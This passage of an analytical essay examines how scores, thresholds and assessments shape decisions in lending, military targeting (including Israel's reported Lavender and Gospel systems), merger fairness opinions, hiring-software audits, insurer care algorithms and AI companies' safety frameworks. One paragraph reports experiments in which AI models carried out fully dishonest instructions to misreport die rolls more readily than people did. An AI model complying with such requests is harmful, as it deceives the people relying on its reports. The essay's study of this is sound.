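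With a complicated model, the lender usually has to work out the reasons for a rejection after the model has scored the applicant, and the commentary allows more than one method. The lender can compare the applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants. Suppose a rejected applicant got 40 points for their level of debt and 30 for the length of their credit history. If people who only just qualified averaged 60 and 35, the main problem by that comparison is debt. If all applicants averaged 65 on both, the main problem by that comparison is the short history. The model scored both factors, but a lender that gives only one reason can decide which one to give by choosing the method.

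The lender can check a reason it worked out after the decision by changing that factor and rerunning the model, which is much easier than finding out what would have changed a judge's mind. In the example, raising the debt score to 60 would get the applicant the loan, while raising the history score to 35 would not. A reason that a person or chatbot wrote from the application, without checking it against the model, could sound just as plausible even if the factor it cites had no effect on the score.

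Even when a lender's denial letter gives an accurate reason, such as the applicant's debts, it leaves out the lender's choice of model. If an equally accurate model would have approved the applicant, that choice also decided the outcome.

### Telling a correction from an adjustment to order

Lenders and banks do have to fix mistakes. Loan officers mistype incomes, some models overstate risk, and Credit Suisse's exposure figures were unreliable for a time. A rule against changing anything after a bad result would leave those errors uncorrected.

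But a set of corrections can be misleading even if each one is right. Suppose typing errors cause a lender to reject 100 good applicants and approve 100 bad ones. An officer who rechecks only the rejections will fix the first 100 errors and leave the others, so all the remaining mistakes favour approval. The same thing happens when a bank re-examines a model only after it has produced an unwelcome number. To avoid this, the lender or bank would have to check the results it likes just as carefully.

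At Berg's bank, ratings that had failed on the first attempt improved by about 0.6 notches on average, while those that had passed hardly changed. Honest corrections would also produce some difference, since errors that hurt the applicant are more common among failures. But they should have made the ratings better at predicting default, and these changes didn't. This is the most convincing evidence against the officers, although it took a year of repayment records to collect, and such evidence comes too late for rare events such as the collapse of a large client.

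A quicker check is whether a change lasts only as long as the reason for it. Credit Suisse adopted the milder scenario partly because Archegos's shares were supposed to be easy to sell. In the January 2021 credit review, Archegos estimated that selling everything would take two weeks to a month, up from a few days in earlier years. If easy selling had been the real reason, the bank should have returned to the severe scenario immediately, but it kept the milder one for several more weeks.

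Requiring approval from someone who doesn't profit from the result also helps. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank where risk managers had to approve loans above a certain level of risk. Their involvement cut defaults by more than half. Credit Suisse also had a separate credit-risk department, but it agreed to the milder scenario. One of its analysts complained days later that the business's risk unit no longer had people with "a backbone".

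## Setting thresholds and shortening human review: military targeting

Credit Suisse doubled one of the limits that Archegos had breached. Armed forces also set numerical limits, such as how many civilians an officer may put at risk without asking a superior, and they can raise those limits just as easily. They can also lower the score at which a person becomes a possible target, or give officers less time to check each case. They can make any of these changes without rewriting a tool or falsifying its inputs.

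### From nomination to approval

The US military's targeting process is unusually well documented. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing published by the American Civil Liberties Union, sets out the steps. Someone nominates a target, which can be a person, building or piece of equipment. Intelligence agencies check what and where it is, and vote on it. Other staff check that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire. Analysts then choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Finally, a commander weighs that harm against the military advantage and approves the strike, rejects it or refers it upwards.

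| Step | Question | Number, if any | Who sets the cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nomination | Who might be a target? | A score for resemblance to known fighters, where a military uses one | The military using the tool |
| Identification | Is this a lawful target? | None (the US standard is "reasonable certainty") | No numerical cut-off |
| Civilian harm | How many civilians would the strike kill or injure? | Casualty estimate | No cut-off at this step |
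| Proportionality | Would that harm be excessive for the advantage gained? | None | No numerical cut-off |
| Approval | Who may authorise the strike? | Casualty cut-off | Political leaders and senior commanders |

### How a casualty estimate determines who must approve

US analysts estimate civilian harm in up to five stages. They start by drawing a wide zone around the target, and if it contains nothing civilian they can stop. Otherwise they look for a way to keep civilians out of danger, such as using a guided weapon, setting the fuse so that the bomb explodes underground, or attacking from another direction. If that fails, they estimate the casualties:

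$$\text{casualties} = \text{affected area} \times \text{population density} \times \text{casualty factor}$$

The population density comes from tables with separate values for day and night. The casualty factor adjusts for how badly the weapon would affect the people there. In an invented example, a bomb would affect 2,000 square metres of housing, and the table gives 10 people per 1,000 square metres at night and 3 by day. With a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimate is 5 casualties at night and 1.5 by day.

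The analysts then compared the estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off, which BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes as the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause without senior approval. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an estimate above the cut-off sent the target to a special review. According to the 2009 briefing, only the president or the defence secretary could approve a target in that review. With a cut-off of 3, the invented strike would need senior approval at night but not during the day.

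The cut-off doesn't determine whether a strike is lawful. The daytime strike could be unlawful if the target were a lookout of little importance, and the night-time strike could be lawful if the target were about to launch a major attack. The 2015 instruction says the method can include policy limits stricter than the law and doesn't change commanders' legal obligations.

The estimate can also be badly wrong. The method assumes that weapons work as designed and leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians. In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives planted by ISIS and killed more than 100 civilians. Defense Daily reports that the approving officer didn't know the civilians were in the building, and that the general who investigated concluded the officer would have refused the strike if he had known. If that is right, a better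 estimate would have changed the decision.

### Why the United States adopted cut-offs and then dropped them

Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the campaign against ISIS, told Defense Daily how the cut-offs began. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten was convinced they were bodyguards. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that lawyers "could be told to stand down" when an estimate fell below them. By this account, the cut-off was meant to settle arguments in favour of striking. Gersten isn't a neutral witness, because he thinks commanders should make these decisions themselves.

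The same limit could also restrain commanders. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported a looser policy that April. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired general, thought a limit of zero went far beyond what the law required and gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

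Gersten also said that when he asked to exceed the cut-off, the head of Central Command agreed "100 times out of 100". As with the surveillance court, the referral may still have had an effect. Gersten may have asked only about strikes he could defend, and other officers may have chosen a smaller bomb to avoid having to ask. But if he never expected a refusal, the cut-off mainly slowed him down.

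The Pentagon removed the cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. It kept the estimates, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still includes the casualty worksheet.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations about the use of scores in targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, relies mainly on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to find targets.

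Israeli officers said a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The system learned features that known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad shared, such as patterns of communication, and looked for them in everyone else. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, officers checked a random sample of several hundred and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence, the officers said.

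Officers said the only remaining check on suspected junior militants was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. An officer identified as B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, sometimes just listening to a voice, and said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He also said that when the army was short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Officers said that on a few occasions it permitted more than 100 for a senior commander.

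The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings, rather than people, as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on seven anonymous current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One said his superiors judged the unit by how many targets it generated. Another said someone looked at each target before an attack but didn't need to spend long on it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told an interviewer that in 2021 the military's AI produced 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year in the past.

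If these accounts are right, Lavender's score had far more influence than the bail scores, which judges could cite or ignore. It was the human check that justified decisions, because it could hardly change them unless the target was a woman. The score determined who was on the list, and the demand for targets partly determined its length.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that they had no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a longer account, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) call it "completely false" that the tools select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike unlawfully.

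According to the IDF, a trained analyst must identify every target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. Habsora suggests objects that may have a military use, and the analyst has to examine the basis for each suggestion independently. A person's presence in Lavender can't be the only reason for treating them as a target. A separate operational commander decides whether to strike after consulting other professionals. Before each attack, the procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm, so no fixed number of deaths could be acceptable for a whole category of people. The IDF says the tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error.

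Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers described what their units did, so both accounts could be partly accurate. But some of the IDF's earlier statements are hard to reconcile with the denials. In November 2023, its spokesperson said Habsora used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". In a lecture earlier that year, the head of a military AI centre said his team had used a system in 2021 to find dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, ranking the results and choosing a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing a system other than Lavender, but it was clearly meant to predict who was a militant.

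The officers' accounts aren't fully consistent either. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, yet the army reportedly approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another said the army was still expanding the list a few weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. These differences affect how many deaths can be attributed to the shortened review.

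The best later evidence is a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024). It is based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, mostly anonymous, and on dozens of military records. At least eight officers said the amount of verification varied between units. Some units treated a man as a militant only if they had overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

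This supports the claim that some units relied on a listing alone, but not that the whole army did. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately concluded that four of the military's digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI, a British defence think tank, judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that Israel had used AI more for speed than accuracy, but said outsiders couldn't fully check the reports without access to the systems.

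### What a 10% error rate means at scale

Suppose a tool flags people as militants and 10% of those it flags are not. Reviewers can spend either 20 seconds or 30 minutes on each person:

| People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Hours at 20 seconds each | Hours at 30 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.6 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 111 | 10,000 |

Fifty reviewers working ten-hour days could check the longer list in a little over two hours if they spent 20 seconds on each name, but they would need 20 days if they spent 30 minutes. One officer defended the quick check by saying that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant.

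The value of the extra time depends on how many more mistakes it catches. If the 30-minute review catches 80% of them and the 20-second check catches 10%, the longer review spares 1,400 more people on the longer list. It takes about 9,900 more hours, or roughly seven hours for each additional person spared, not counting relatives who would have died in the same house. An army could also review only as many people as it had time for and not attack the rest.

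A sample check like the one the officers described can justify quick reviews only for cases similar to those in the sample. If the army lowers the threshold, the new names will look less like known militants and will probably be wrong more often. Suppose a lower threshold adds 10,000 people to the list of 20,000, and 40% of the new names are wrong. The number of people wrongly flagged would rise from 2,000 to 6,000 and the overall error rate would double to 20%, but officers could still truthfully say that the tool had passed a test with 90% accuracy.

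Some evidence suggests this happened with Lavender. If 90% of the 37,000 people had been militants, about 33,000 would have been. +972 Magazine put Israel's estimate at roughly 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, so the system would have had to find nearly all of them. Islamic Jihad's members would raise the total, and the estimates are rough. B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system started selecting police officers and civil defence workers. Because Hamas runs Gaza's government, some of them might have counted as correct in a check for Hamas affiliation without being lawful targets.

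### Raising the permitted number of civilian deaths

The evidence on permitted civilian harm is stronger, because Kingsley's team saw military orders and checked their content with officers. Israeli protocols had four levels of risk, which allowed at most 0, 5, 10 or 20 civilian deaths. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached 10. On the afternoon of 7 October, the military leadership made 20 the standard limit and let mid-ranking officers apply it to strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters.

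A hypothetical set of 100 proposed strikes illustrates the effect of such a change. Analysts expect no civilian deaths in 40 of the strikes, 3 deaths each in 25, 8 each in 15, 15 each in 12, and more than 20 each in the remaining 8.

| Limit | Strikes an officer can approve alone | Expected civilian deaths in those strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 65 | 75 |
| 10 | 80 | 195 |
| 20 | 92 | 375 |

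The analysts do the same calculation and the same officer signs the same form, whatever the limit is. An auditor who checked only that each strike had an estimate below the limit would find nothing wrong at any of the limits.

The limit may also affect which strikes people propose. When officers can't endanger anyone else, they have to wait until a fighter is alone, but with a limit of 20 civilian deaths they can bomb his home at night. One officer told +972 Magazine that in the past, the military did not always approve a strike on a home when the estimate was five civilian deaths or fewer. Another said that under a general directive set at five, officers could strike every target with an estimate of five or fewer.

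Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere. The higher limit was one cause, but Israel also hit far more targets, used heavy bombs and made warning shots optional. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed, but said it had followed the law in a war unlike any other, against an enemy hiding among civilians and in tunnels. A senior officer said the leadership had believed Israel's existence was at stake. That belief could be a reason to accept more risk, but it doesn't show that killing any particular junior fighter was worth 20 civilian lives.

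The estimates were often crude. When officers lacked time to watch a building, they assumed that its residents had left at the same rate as people in the surrounding area, which they estimated from mobile phone signals. In November 2023, Israel struck a house in a largely deserted part of Gaza City and said it was targeting a tunnel. The formula would have predicted only a handful of people inside. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were sheltering there and at least 42 died. That month, senior American officers began warning that the model was dangerously imprecise.

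### Whether the tools restrained or licensed force

Some of the same testimony suggests that numerical limits can restrain an army. B. said that after the first week, the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to 5, which made attacks "really difficult" because officers couldn't bomb a house with the whole family at home. The estimates were therefore changing decisions about individual strikes. The army later raised the limit again. If it did so because the lower limit was blocking strikes it wanted, the estimates constrained officers only as much as their commanders allowed.

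The leadership also tightened the rules. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, and by late January they needed it for nearly all such deadly strikes. A score might also restrain individuals. B., who had lost people on 7 October, trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, but he also said the machine's coldness made the killing easier.

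Militaries are still extending the technology. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, an Israeli colonel describes how digital systems gave headquarters, soldiers, pilots and ships the same data during a later campaign in Iran and Lebanon. Sharing data could help someone notice a mistake, but it could also spread the mistake faster.

To find out which effect dominated, investigators would need a dated log of every change to the score threshold and the casualty limit, with the reasons. If thresholds fell whenever the list of targets ran short, they were being set to meet the demand for strikes. Investigators would also need to know how long reviewers spent on each person, what intelligence they opened and whom they rejected. Independent analysts could review a sample of the same cases without knowing the outcome. Records of strikes that officers cancelled, delayed or carried out with a smaller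 bomb would show where an estimate had saved lives. Under a limit of 20, investigators could also check whether casualty estimates clustered at 19 and 20.

Checking whether casualty estimates are accurate requires counting the dead after a strike. Eleven officers told the Times that the Israeli military rarely tried to do this, even in its post-strike reviews. Marc Garlasco, a former US targeting official, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon never checked its predictions against actual deaths. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to measure how well one particular tool reduced casualties, because many other factors affect the toll. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that it was both practical and necessary, because the predictions differed from the outcomes.

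## Assessments that no decision depends on: boards, audits and impact assessments

A casualty estimate determined who had to approve a strike, but many other assessments have no effect on any decision. A law or a board requires the document but attaches no consequence to its findings, so even an honest and accurate assessment leaves the decision unchanged.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened with US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Some of these helped, but an employer could have all of them and go on hiring as before. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. She found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers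 in effect helped define what the law required.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't check the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. An auditor might confirm that every hospital ward has a completed hygiene form without seeing anybody wash their hands. Power described much of this as ritual, which reassures people like the unread files in Feldman and March's theory. But he also thought audits changed organisations, because people rearrange their work to leave records that an auditor can check. An audit can therefore have large effects even if nobody acts on its findings.

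### Paying for an opinion that a price is fair

When one company buys another, the directors often pay an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a valuation concluding that the price is fair. A typical opinion gives a range of fair prices, as the Journal of Accountancy explains, and the deal price should fall inside it. Suppose a bank values a company at $40 to $60 a share, and the board has agreed to sell at $43. The bank would have called $50 or $59 fair too. With 100 million shares, the top of the range is $2 billion higher than the bottom, and the opinion gives the directors no reason to prefer one to the other.

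Boards buy fairness opinions largely because of one lawsuit. In 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, who had agreed to sell the company without informing themselves adequately about its value. The law almost never requires a fairness opinion, but *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) describes it as effectively mandatory for the directors of a company receiving an offer. Critics say the banks that write the opinions, which often have ties to the deal, have an incentive to rationalise a price the two sides have already negotiated.

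Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, studied mergers from 1994 to 2003. About 80% of target companies and 37% of acquirers obtained an opinion. The targets' opinions didn't affect deal outcomes, as one would expect if boards buy them for legal protection. (The 20% of targets that went without may have been unusual, though, which makes the comparison less reliable.)

The opinions acquirers obtained did seem to matter. Acquirers with an opinion paid a lower premium over the target's market price, and the premium was lower still when several advisers gave opinions. Acquirers were much less likely than targets to get an opinion, so those that paid for one may really have wanted the answer. But careful boards may both bargain harder and ask for more advice, in which case the lower premium would reflect their caution rather than the opinion.

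Investors, however, reacted less favourably when the acquirer had an opinion. Its shares returned 2.3% less when the deal was announced, especially if it was paying a high premium. Perhaps investors took the opinion as a sign that the directors expected criticism. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, looked at deals from 1996 to 2011 and found no harm to shareholders after accounting for which companies choose to get an opinion. The lower return may therefore come from the kind of deal that makes directors want protection from criticism.

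*The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, a doctoral thesis, found that acquirers' banks valued targets well above the offer price on average. A valuation that high can hardly stop a purchase. If acquirers' opinions lower the premium, I expect the effect comes more from the advisers' part in the bargaining than from their valuations. The valuations by targets' banks were right on average and gave the market new information. When one of these banks valued the target above the offer price, the acquirer's shares tended to do better once shareholders could read the opinion, presumably because the acquirer was getting a bargain.

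### New York City's audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias. The employer has to publish the results and tell applicants about the tool in the job listing.

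The audit compares how often the tool favours each group. If it advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.6 (30 divided by 50). A common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law only requires the employer to publish the ratio, and the city's guidance confirms that the employer doesn't have to fix the tool or stop using it. Other laws prohibit discrimination, so a rejected applicant could use the ratio in a lawsuit. This gives an employer with a bad result a good reason not to publish it.

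Few employers posted audit reports or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and the employer makes the first judgement about whether its tool does. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, and that it therefore doesn't need an audit. Unlike a bail judge who wants protection from blame, an employer gains by playing down the score's influence. Outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that has no tool or one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should think hard about how much discretion to give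 the companies they regulate.

Enforcement was also weak. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems included inaccurate reviews of companies' compliance and poor handling of complaints. RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. That should produce more audits, but an employer will still be free to publish a bad result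 and keep using the same tool.

### Impact assessments and regulatory analysis

A 2019 directive requires Canadian federal departments that want to automate decisions about people to fill in an impact assessment questionnaire. The answers produce an impact level from I to IV, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review, human involvement and approval. But no level rules a system out, and the department scores its own project.

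The directive requires the assessment before the system goes into service. By then the department may have chosen a supplier, signed a contract and trained its staff, so the assessment can still lead to added safeguards but probably can't change the choice of system. The government also asks departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when that choice is easier to change. Systematic evidence on what departments do is scarce. The published form doesn't record when a department settled on a system, so readers can't tell from it whether the assessment came before that decision.

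The United States has a much longer record with benefit–cost analysis of regulations. In 1981 President Reagan ordered executive branch agencies to analyse every major new rule, and later presidents kept the requirement. An agency sends its analysis to the Office of Management and Budget, which accepts the rule or suggests changes. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) reviewed the research and found no evidence that the analyses had a significant general impact.

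Many of the analyses were too incomplete to guide a choice. In a sample of 74 analyses of environmental rules, 69% gave no figures for net benefits. Agencies also issued rules whose estimated costs exceeded their estimated benefits. This was true of 14 of the 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 with usable figures, and the excess totaled about $2.8 billion a year. The Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, couldn't build a dam unless its estimated benefits exceeded its costs. Some of the 14 may still have been good rules with benefits that nobody could price, or Congress may have left the agency little choice.

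Scott Farrow, an economist whose work Hahn and Tetlock describe, tested the effect of oversight on 69 rules proposed between 1967 and 1991. The rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the adopted ones, though they should have cost far more if officials had been screening out the worst-value rules. The final rules were also no better value than the proposals. In 2006, the Office of Management and Budget accepted 27% of 600 rules unchanged and 69% with changes but, as with the surveillance court, those totals alone don't show how much the review achieved.

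The best counterexample is leaded petrol. The Reagan administration came into office planning to scrap a rule that phased out lead. An initial analysis found benefits so far above the costs that officials quickly organised a more detailed one. The second analysis estimated that a much tighter limit would bring net benefits of $4 billion to $20 billion over four years, mostly from lower blood pressure in adults. The administration then adopted a tighter rule than the one it had planned to scrap. The official in charge of the review credited the analysis, and it's hard to see what else would have reversed the administration's position.

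Economists who worked on 12 environmental rules all said that analysis had improved the rules, by cutting costs in every case and raising benefits in five. They had an interest in saying so, and some added that analysis mostly settled details, such as how strict a limit should be, without changing how officials saw the problem. Analysis may also deter agencies from proposing bad rules, which Farrow's test would not detect. Hahn and Tetlock put the cost of the whole system at roughly $100 million a year. Improving one rule by $1 billion once a decade would cover that cost, so an assessment that usually changes nothing can still be worth requiring.

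### Algorithms that predict how long a patient needs care

The lawsuits over US health insurers' algorithms concern decisions that may not have depended on the doctor's assessment. The main case is about UnitedHealth and nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient who has left hospital with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. The patients are in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

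Potter (2026) sets out the allegations in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped, allegedly because of the algorithm. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the industry, also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, with staff who missed it at risk of discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement, but if it applied to a coordinator's average, long stays could offset short ones.

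UnitedHealth denies the allegations. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care and says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but can't deny it. When a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

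Both sides could be partly right. Even if the physicians judge every case independently, the coordinators decide which cases reach them. A coordinator under pressure to match the prediction might approve care until the predicted day and then refer the patient to a physician. In that case, the algorithm would influence who loses coverage even though a physician made every denial.

The plaintiffs' best-known figure, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, is weaker than it sounds because it counts only denials that patients appealed. Patients won about 90% of those appeals, but they appealed only about 0.2% of denials. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Reversals are also common across Medicare Advantage, where patients appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and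 won more than 80% of the time. If the plaintiffs' figures are right, they show that the first review was unreliable in the cases that were appealed, and that UnitedHealth rarely faced consequences for its denials.

A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth started using the company and the tool together, so either could be the cause. Denial rates at inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals could help separate their effects, because naviHealth also reviews stays there but doesn't use nH Predict. If denials rose just as much there, the tool probably wasn't responsible. But the magistrate judge ruled in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) that policies and practices at those facilities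 were irrelevant to the case.

The same order, from March 2026, gave the plaintiffs much of the other material they wanted, including documents on the tool's purpose, staff incentives and UnitedHealth's internal AI review board. It left out the source code, but they could find out whether the tool affected decisions without it, by checking whether coverage tended to end on the predicted day, including for patients who recovered more slowly than expected.

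The surviving claims in the lawsuit mostly concern whether clinical staff and physicians decided insurance claims, as UnitedHealth's policy documents promised. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the algorithm replaced the promised review. The court hasn't decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), it gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members and told the parties to be ready for trial by December 2027. Those dates may slip, since the court told the parties to propose extensions in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September.

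Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. Cigna faces one over a different system, PxDx, which allegedly let its doctors reject claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna has defended PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. If the allegation is true, the doctors' signatures on those rejections met a company requirement but are not evidence that the doctors reviewed the claims.

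### Why a manager might want a tool in between

A manager who wants fewer days of care could tell staff to cut off particular patients, but few people would want to give that order. It is easier to set a target and leave a tool and its users to apply it to each patient. Experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues, published in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, suggest that people are more willing to cheat when they can delegate in this way. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to do the reporting. When they only had to set the machine a goal between accuracy and profit, honesty fell to between 12% and 16%.

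People who set a machine's goal to profit could get it to lie without telling it to. In later experiments, participants wrote plain-language instructions for either a human or an AI model. They didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people, but the machines were much more likely than people to carry out a fully dishonest request. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it.

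These results don't transfer directly to an insurer or a bank. The participants were playing for small sums, no patient suffered if they lied, and they had no regulator or reputation to worry about. A real manager has more to lose and more to gain. The experiments used AI models from 2025, so the rates at which the models obeyed are probably out of date. The experiments also studied people delegating an action, while most of the assessments here are documents that somebody else reads.

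The effect of vague goals seems more likely to carry over, because it depends on how people give instructions and not on which machine receives them, so it could apply to human subordinates too. Berg's loan officers had a volume target and control over the inputs, and nobody needed to tell them to falsify an income. None of this shows that UnitedHealth's managers adopted nH Predict to avoid giving uncomfortable orders. The court has ordered the company to hand over documents on the tool's goals and on staff incentives, which would be much better evidence of their motives than die-roll experiments.

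## Release thresholds at AI companies and what happened when they were reached

New York lets an employer keep using a tool after publishing a bad audit of it. AI companies' safety frameworks are supposed to prevent this. In a safety framework, a company publishes in advance which safeguards it will need if tests show that a model could do particular dangerous things, such as help someone build a biological weapon.

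These rules began as voluntary promises. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, following an international summit in Seoul the year before. California and the EU have since introduced legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with them, but OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks.

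### From a test result to a decision

A framework starts with a capability threshold, a description of what a model must be able to do to make some severe harm much more likely. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

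The company then has to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. Nobody can safely test an attack on a real power grid, so evaluators use substitutes, such as asking the model to exploit known bugs in a sealed environment, and experts interpret the results. If the model has reached the threshold, the company needs certain safeguards before it releases the model or, at the higher levels, before it continues development. Finally, somebody has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

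At the end of 2025, four of the frameworks compared like this:

| Company | Thresholds cover | If a model reaches one | Who signs off | Who may amend the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release (High) or during development too (Critical) | Leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, after the same group's review |
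| Anthropic | Weapons, AI research | Stricter safeguards, or a pause if it can't provide them | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, AI research and others | A safety case before general release | Internal governance bodies | Google |
| Amazon | Weapons, cybersecurity, automated AI research | No release until safeguards are in place | Senior leadership | Amazon |

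All four companies do most of the testing themselves. Google DeepMind also sets an alert level below each threshold, so it has time to prepare. But each company decides whether the model it wants to sell has passed, and can rewrite the rules. OpenAI's board is a partial check on this. Peters reported in The Verge in 2024 that a board committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

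### What the texts oblige companies to do

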